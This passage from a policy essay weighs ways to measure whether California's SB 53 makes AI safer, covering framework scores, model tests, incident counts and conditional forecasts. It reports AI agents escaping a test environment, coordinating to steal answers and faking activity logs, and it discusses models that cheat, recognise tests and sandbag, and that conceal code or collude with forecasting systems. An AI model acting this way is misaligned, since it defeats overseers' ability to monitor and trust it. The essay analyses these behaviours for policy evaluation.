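These figures describe 2025 and can't show an effect by themselves, but they could serve as a baseline. A researcher could score the same companies again on the same criteria and use difference-in-differences to compare those the law covers with the others, though twelve companies is a small sample to split into two groups.

The scores measure promises on paper, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. SB 53 might lower them. Companies can be fined under the law for breaking their own frameworks, so their lawyers have a reason to replace precise commitments with vague ones. A company might then test its models more thoroughly than before and still receive a worse score. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that most companies used phrases such as "as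 appropriate" for major decisions.

Outsiders know less about whether companies keep their promises. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California has since passed a law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models.

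#### How models behave in tests

Researchers can also test the models themselves. Suppose a testing company gives AI agents from several developers the same set of tasks and finds that one developer's model cheats in 1 percent of runs and a rival's in 50 percent.

The gap would show that developers can build models that rarely cheat, at least on these tasks. Both developers are subject to the law, so the gap would not show that the law had worked. It could come from differences in the models' size or training.

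Tests have an advantage over other evidence because researchers can repeat them on old models. If developers still offer models from 2024 and 2025, the testing company could run the same tasks on them and build a record for the period before SB 53. The evaluator would still need to know how cheating would have changed without the law as models became more capable. It could have increased because stronger models may find more ways to cheat, or decreased because they may complete more tasks without cheating.

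#### Incidents that the state did not count

California has not published any figures on incidents under SB 53, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* does not yet list any summary as filed. According to the news organisation CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the incident reports themselves through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets from the versions that lawmakers receive.

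Reports under SB 53 will not necessarily include the best-known incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to escape from an internal test and were trying to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said the attack had not met the threshold for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it and gave outside investigators limited access.

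SB 53 sets its reporting threshold close to disaster. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute, lists among the reportable incidents a catastrophic risk that has already materialised and the unauthorised transfer of a model's weights. The NRC tracks events much earlier in the sequence leading to an accident. In 2024 its analysts read 165 reports and found nine precursors, nearly all of them far from a meltdown.

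Calculating the risk of a catastrophe requires knowing both the number of near misses and the chance that each becomes a catastrophe. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the governor's office dated November 18, 2026, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Suppose there were 36 in a year. The yearly risk would be about 3.6 percent if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, but about 0.04 percent if the chance was 1 in 100,000. Nuclear analysts calculate this chance from a detailed model of the plant and long records of how its parts fail, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI agent loose on the internet.

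The failures are also unlikely to be independent. Some of OpenAI's agents that got past one barrier, the closed test environment, also faked parts of their own activity logs, which weakened another barrier, the monitoring that should have caught them. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would underestimate the risk, as with the badly maintained generators.

### When a law changes the count

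A law that makes companies report incidents can increase the number on record while it reduces the number that happen. In this invented case, true incidents fall by a fifth:

| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share that reaches the record | 20% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 48 |

Recorded incidents rose 2.4-fold, so the law reduced true incidents only if the share of incidents that were recorded rose by more than that. The share tripled, so true incidents fell. A researcher who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that they had more than doubled.

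In later years, the error can go the other way. A company can report only the incidents it finds, and reporting them may lead to fines, bad publicity or an investigation like the one California's attorney general opened into the OpenAI attack. Suppose companies respond by checking half as many of their agents' logs, and the share of incidents that get recorded drops from 60 to 30 percent. If true incidents rise from 80 to 90, recorded incidents fall from 48 to 27, which makes the law look very effective.

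Publicity also changes the share of incidents that developers disclose, with or without a law. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made more incidents public. Some of these might have stayed secret if there had been less publicity.

A second source of reports can help estimate how many incidents companies do not report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a state portal that accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. Suppose companies report 48 incidents and other people independently report 20, including 12 that the companies also reported. The companies then reported 60 percent of the incidents that other people reported. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were 80 in total. The true number is probably higher, because companies are more likely to report an incident that outsiders have noticed.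 Only the state could do this calculation, because its published summaries will not identify individual incidents.

#### What a baseline from before the law would need

The NRC faced the same lack of earlier data and partly solved it. Its first major report, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979, nearly all of them from before the programme existed. Analysts could score these events later because they were on record. The equivalent for AI would be developers' internal logs from 2024 and 2025. Researchers would have to search them with the same tools and definition of an incident that they use for later years. If developers have deleted the logs, researchers cannot replace them.

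The baseline also needs a measure of exposure. Langlois and colleagues, for example, divided boiler explosions by person-miles. If incidents double while agents work five times as many hours, the rate per hour falls by 60 percent. The public still faces twice as many incidents, so an evaluator should report both the rate and the total.

The definition of a reportable incident may soon change. In November, the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting. If legislators adopt the recommendation, the number of reports will rise even if incidents become no more common. Officials could count incidents under both definitions for a year or two so that researchers can join the old series to the new one.

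The recommendations also create a confounder. California is proposing stricter rules after a year of alarming incidents, so a comparison across years or states could find that strict rules are correlated with frequent incidents. That correlation would not show that the rules caused the incidents.

### Improving the score instead of safety

Companies can raise their scores without becoming safer. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. It could get most of the way there by copying its competitors' text. If a law or an investor rewarded high scores, some companies would probably do this, and the scores would become a less accurate measure of companies' actual practices just as people began to rely on them.

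A developer could also train a model on the scenarios in a public test until it passed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to choose their own measures, protect them from gaming and see confidential records of how a company makes safety decisions. They note that most outside assessments still rely on public information. Developers can also influence whether and when assessors publish.

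A private test can leak when an evaluator runs it through the developer's servers, because the developer receives the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. Technical safeguards also kept Google's secrets from the evaluators. The pilot could not verify everything, so the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process. But it shows that evaluators can make it much harder for a developer to train a model to the test.

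Hidden prompts don't stop a model from recognising a test, because the model itself still sees them. It may then behave better than it does in ordinary use, or conceal a dangerous ability (researchers call this concealment sandbagging). Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs, both in tests and in ordinary use. Its successor cheats just as often in ordinary use but recognises half of the tests and never cheats in those. The measured rate drops to 5 percent. If a safety law took effect between the two releases, an evaluator might credit it with halving the rate of cheating, even though the rate in ordinary use had not changed.

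Researchers can check a test's reliability by comparing its results with a sample of the model's real work, which requires the developer's cooperation and some protection for customers' privacy. If the two rates differ, the one from real work is the better measure of safety. Comparing the gap before and after the law would also show whether the test had become less reliable.

### Combining imperfect measures

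An evaluator can combine these measures. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for using many kinds of evidence, including incident reports, outside evaluations and whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mixture for audits. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

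The gain from combining measures depends on whether they can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a law works and that it does nothing. She has three measures, and each is twice as likely to improve if the law works as if it does nothing. If one improves, her estimate of the chance that the law works should rise to 67 percent. If all three improve and their errors are unrelated, it should rise to 89 percent. But if all three come from documents that a company wrote about itself, the second and third add almost nothing, and her estimate should stay close to 67 percent.

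Framework scores, hidden tests and incidents found by outsiders would make a better set of measures. A company can raise its score by polishing its framework, but that doesn't affect what security researchers find on other companies' servers. A model that recognises tests can make the hidden tests unreliable without affecting the framework scores.

The order in which changes occur is also evidence of whether a law worked. If SB 53 makes AI safer in the way its supporters expect, companies should change their testing first, then their models should do better on hidden tests, and only then should incidents per hour of agent work fall. The changes should also be largest at the companies that had the most to improve. If incidents fell before any company had changed its practices, something other than the law would probably be the cause. If practices improved everywhere but agents kept escaping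 at the same rate, the law would have changed what companies do without making their models safer.

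## Expert and market forecasts conditional on a policy

Incident counts and model tests accumulate only after a law takes effect, so legislators deciding whether to pass it can ask forecasters instead. A researcher defines an outcome, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, and asks for its probability twice, once supposing that a policy is in place and once that it isn't. Each answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another occurs. Hazard models such as Gan's also depend on judgement, but in a conditional forecast the forecasters judge how the policy affects the harm without needing equations to link the two.

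### Forecasts of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and how much of that added risk safeguards would remove. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no conditions and then under various assumptions about AI.

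| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of gene-synthesis orders | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI companies keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Major economies also require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they are buying. The group's median forecasts imply that these measures together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI. But the difference between group medians need not match the effect any one expert expected.

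Most experts expected AI to reach the capabilities they were asked about between 2030 and 2040. Tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team of virologists in April 2025. The experts' conditional forecasts implied that their estimate for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5 percent. Some months later, the Institute surveyed another panel about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, and the median was still 0.3 percent. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters may not update as much as they say they will.

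### Forecasts of AI policy and catastrophe

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median forecasts from a two-day workshop that the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in 2023. Participants put the chance that AI agents would start improving their own software at 90 percent if governments did nothing, 67 percent with rules to stop agents from calling the language models they run on, and 60 percent if the United States also made it illegal to publish powerful models openly. They gave the first policy a 7 percent chance of adoption by 2027. On average five or six people answered each question, so one person's change of mind could have moved a median noticeably. Aldred warns against treating the figures as authoritative.

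For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a larger survey, the Institute asked for forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress instead of on a policy. It questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5 and 10 percent.

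Groups of forecasters can disagree widely about these risks. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from an earlier Institute project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, reported a much larger relative gap. The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 percent. If both groups agreed that a law would cut this risk by a tenth, the worried group would expect it to remove two percentage points of risk and the sceptics about one hundredth of a point, so they could still disagree about whether the law was worth its cost.

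A single forecast of risk cannot show a policy's effect. For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years "under current trajectories". To estimate a policy's effect, an evaluator would also need a second forecast of the same risks under that policy, and would need to know which laws the experts had assumed in the first.

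### Why a conditional forecast is not the policy's effect

Even a pair of perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can give the wrong answer about a policy. Suppose nobody yet knows how dangerous a new kind of AI is, but legislators will learn something about the danger before they vote and are more likely to pass a safety law if it is high. Suppose also that the law would halve the risk of catastrophe however dangerous the AI is.

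| | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this being so | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

There is a 16 percent chance that the danger is high and the law passes (0.2 × 0.8), and the same chance that the danger is low and the law passes (0.8 × 0.2). So if the law passes, the danger is equally likely to be high or low, and the chance of catastrophe is 2.75 percent, halfway between 5 and 0.5 percent. If the law fails, the chance that the danger is high is about 6 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 1.5 percent.

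A forecaster who understood all this would correctly answer 2.75 percent with the law and 1.5 percent without it. The law actually halves the risk, from 2.8 percent if it never passed to 1.4 percent if it always passed, but anyone who read the gap between the two forecasts as the law's effect would conclude that it nearly doubles the risk. Danger is a confounder here, as the frightening accident was for countries A and B. Forecasters can't remove it by being more accurate, because the question asks about two different sets of worlds.

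The Metaculus workshop found signs of this pattern in its participants' answers. They thought the United States had a 10 percent chance of limiting training compute by 2025 if no moderate AI catastrophe came first, and a 30 percent chance if one did. A statement of concern from a senior official of a major power was enough to count as a moderate catastrophe. If such a catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening, it would have happened in 75 percent of the scenarios with compute limits and 44 percent of those without, simply because it made limits more likely.

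Selection can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Governments that require gene-synthesis screening may also be better at tracking outbreaks and securing laboratories. An expert who imagines a world with screening may imagine those strengths too, and some of the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent would then be due to them. The forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress have a similar problem. AI might progress slowly because it is hard to build, and that world differs from one in which a law slows a technology that is easy to build. The fivefold difference in risk therefore does not estimate the effect of slowing AI down.

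### Decision markets and their critics

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to compare their options. He later used the name futarchy for a form of government in which voters choose the goals and markets choose the policies. His slides, *Conditional Markets*, explain how to calculate a conditional probability from prices. In the example above, a contract that pays $1 if the law passes and a catastrophe follows should trade at 0.88 cents, and one that pays $1 if the law passes should trade at 32 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives a 2.75 percent chance of catastrophe if the law passes. The matching contracts for the law's failure give 1.5 percent, so a government that followed these prices would reject the law even though it halves the risk.

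Critics have made this objection since at least the 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. The blogger Dynomight gives the fullest version in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose traders expect Tesla's shares to do worse if the board fires Elon Musk. They might think he is a good chief executive, or they might think he is a bad one but a board hostile enough to fire him would harm the company in other ways, and an observer can't tell which from the price.

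Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. Dynomight imagines a coin A that lands heads 60 percent of the time and a coin B that has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and traders in the other coin get their money back. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but coin B is the better bet, because if somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, tried this, the price of coin B went to about 90 percent.

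Hanson accepts that prices can go wrong in this way but thinks the problem is avoidable. In that experiment, the organiser revealed coin B's nature a day before trading closed, so the final prices were right. He argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set prices, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. Dynomight had designed a second version of the experiment to get round this. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and an equal chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature. Until either happens, a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, so coin B would beat even a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. Hanson responds by proposing a fresh market just before every possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

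That could work for a company with a scheduled board vote. It would be harder for a legislature, where members trade favours and read confidential briefings up to the last minute. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also advises letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market. Letting legislators' staff bet on the consequences of their own bills would raise obvious problems.

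*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would remain even with no outside information and the market in full control. Its closest example to a safety law is a bailout that might prevent an economic crisis. Each trader has a rough idea of how likely a crisis is. Approval would suggest that most traders are worried, so every trader expects worse times if the bailout is approved and prices it accordingly. The market could then reject a bailout that would have helped. Hanson thinks large errors of this kind would be rare. The disagreement is mainly about how much traders would learn from the market's decision. They would learn very little about a familiar policy but could learn a lot about AI risk, where estimates run from 0.12 to 20 percent.

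There is little evidence from real markets. Ford once ran markets on whether customers would like particular car features, conditional on the company testing those features. Traders were much too optimistic about features whose contracts had low or middling prices. This could be a selection effect, if traders assumed that Ford would test only promising ideas. But Ford may have refunded some losing bets, which would also have kept those prices up.

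### Three ways to remove the selection

#### Randomising the decision

Deciding by lottery whether to pass the law removes the link between the level of danger and the law's passage. In the invented example, a coin flip would make the conditional forecasts 1.4 and 2.8 percent, which are the correct values. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a design that needs less randomness. The decision-maker can usually follow the forecasts, provided every option keeps some chance of being chosen, and the market divides each payoff by the chance of the option that was chosen. If a law has a 90 percent chance of passing, bets on what happens without it pay ten times as much if it fails. The larger payoff offsets the small chance of failure, so a trader who cares only about average winnings does best by stating an honest belief about each option.

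Dynomight proved that no payout rule can make traders bet their true beliefs when some prices guarantee cancellation. This is compatible with Wang and Pfeiffer's result because their design never makes cancellation certain. However, it requires the decision-maker to sometimes pick an option forecast to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this requirement by scoring forecasts about the rejected options against other forecasters' answers in place of the outcomes, which are never observed.

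Hanson's less drastic suggestion is to reject at random 5 percent of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In the example, this creates a small group of worlds without the law, where the risk is 5.5 percent, exactly twice the risk in worlds that keep the law. But as a reader of his post pointed out, this works only if forecasters condition on the random rejection. If they are asked about all worlds without the law, ordinary rejections far outnumber the random ones, and the forecast rises only from 1.5 to 1.6 percent.

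Settling bets only in randomly decided cases also gives interested parties a reason to manipulate the market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a contractor bidding for government work. If 1 percent of decisions are random and officials follow the market in most of the others, the contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its price in the market, because it could lose that money only in the randomly decided cases. An AI developer that expected a law to cost it billions would have the same incentive to manipulate the market.

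No legislature is likely to pass safety laws by lottery. A regulator could still randomise smaller decisions, such as which developers it audits first.

#### Conditioning on what decision-makers know

The second remedy is to ask for the forecast separately at each level of danger. In the example, the forecasts given high danger are 5 percent with the law and 10 percent without it. Given low danger, they are 0.5 and 1 percent, so the law halves the risk at both levels. For a real law, the researcher would have to list everything that influences both the vote and the outcome, such as recent incidents, classified test results and the mood of the public. If the list leaves out anything important, some of the bias remains.

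#### Asking about the intervention itself

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters what the risk would be if a court struck down California's SB 53 next month on grounds unrelated to AI, rather than what the risk is given that the law exists. They then have no reason to infer anything about danger from the law's absence. Researchers must still trust that forecasters imagined the intended scenario, and nobody can score a forecast about the alternative that never happens.

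Some evidence suggests that forecasters can answer such questions when the effects are measurable. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict 3,068 results from 39 papers using the researchers' study plans. The models did substantially better than a guess of zero or the average effect in other papers, and their stated margins of error were about right. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) posed a harder question about 40 published policy evaluations, asking models what would have happened to an outcome without the policy. How well the models reasoned depended on how intuitive the right answer was. This is discouraging for forecasts about AI laws, since the effects that matter most, such as developers moving abroad or a pause that raises risk, are often unintuitive.

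Simulations let researchers score both halves of a counterfactual forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) runs a simulated world twice, with and without a change such as a switch to a republican government or an extra 500 gold in the treasury. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast about as well as usual when the supposed change altered nothing, but much worse when the government really changed. Such tests could identify forecasters who reason well about interventions, though skill in a simulated world may not carry over to the real one.

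### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes building forecasts into law. Many existing safety policies tie precautions to what a model has already shown it can do. Abaluck worries that this may be too late, or that tests may measure the wrong capabilities. Under his proposal, a public agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead. If the estimate crossed a threshold, regulators would pause development until it fell again. He sees this as a way to set the kind of adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied.

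Abaluck insists that every forecast be as precise as a contract on a betting exchange. In his example, forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 1, 2029, with GPT-7 as a substantial cause. They assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to outside programmers before June 1, 2028 without stronger biological safeguards.

That wording removes most of the ambiguity but not the selection effect. OpenAI would be most likely to skip the safeguards if its tests had found little danger, so an accurate forecast could be low even if releasing the model without safeguards would be a serious mistake. A regulator's vigilance could also lower the forecast. In the invented example, the risk of doing without the law was 2.8 percent, but the forecast for worlds without the law was 1.5 percent, so a trigger set at 2 percent would not have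 gone off.

Inside access is a good partial answer, because it conditions the forecast on what decision-makers know. A system that had read OpenAI's test results would report something close to 10 percent or 1 percent instead of an average over possible worlds. But the access has to be complete. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for companies that hide information, but concedes that nobody can entirely prevent AI models from concealing code from the forecasting systems. He also suggests keeping secret which systems do the forecasting, so that developers' models can't easily collude with them.

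Abaluck says that forecasts of counterfactuals are in principle more relevant to decisions than the forecasts he proposes. Regulators want to know how much each possible rule would change the risk. He defends the simpler forecasts by arguing that counterfactual ones would depend heavily on the details of each rule, and that a high probability of disaster shows that some action is needed, though not which. This defense is reasonable if the forecasts serve only as a warning. But his scheme also calls for a specific response, a pause, which can raise risk if models already in use are dangerous or developers keep buying chips. The regulator would therefore need a second forecast, of the risk with a pause. Abaluck's rule for ending a pause doesn't supply one, because it uses the risk if development resumes.

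The threshold for action is also unsettled. Abaluck thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action, and leaves lower figures to further work. He wanted superforecasters to supplement the AI systems until the systems matched them. In his comparison, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. More recently, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* cites work by the Institute in which AI did better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Forecasters can improve their methods by checking geopolitical predictions against what happened, but they could not learn from human extinction after it occurred.

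### Testing forecasts on nearer events

Even if nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe, researchers can score the same forecasters on events that could precede one. Abaluck suggests using release dates, unreleased models' benchmark results and security failures short of disaster. The scores would show whether, at least for common events, those given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten.

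A randomised trial is a better test for anyone who claims to forecast effects, because it observes both outcomes. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Half had the internet and half also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters predicted the share in each group that would complete all three core tasks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

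| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though with only 17 virologists this ranking is only suggestive. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about how much today's models could help a novice.

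The forecasters changed their estimates only a little after learning about their errors. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also estimated the chance they would give after a future trial, and the median was 0.7 percent if a quarter of novices with AI succeeded and only 5 percent of those without it did. A researcher could repeat the trial and check whether the forecasters update as they said they would, which would test the kind of conditional answer that the 2025 biorisk study relied on.

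Researchers also need to know which nearer events would change forecasts of long-term risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecasts of extinction. A question scored highly if its event was reasonably likely and would change the forecasts substantially. The top question, about AI causing many deaths while governments respond ineffectively, scored 6.3 percent of the possible maximum. A popular question about compute restrictions from a forecasting platform scored 0.13 percent.

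That last figure doesn't necessarily mean the superforecasters thought compute restrictions don't reduce risk. They may have thought the answer was already certain, which also lowers the score. Or they may have thought that restrictions would make AI safer but that governments would impose them only if AI looked dangerous, so the two considerations cancelled out. A score based on conditional forecasts can't separate these explanations.

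Forecasters' accuracy on near-term events may also be a poor guide to their accuracy on distant ones. In 2022 the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its questions have since resolved. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that standard by then. But according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, and the best forecasters were about as worried as the worst. A legislature could use such records to choose whom to ask about next year's security incidents, but they would not help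 it choose between the worried group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent.
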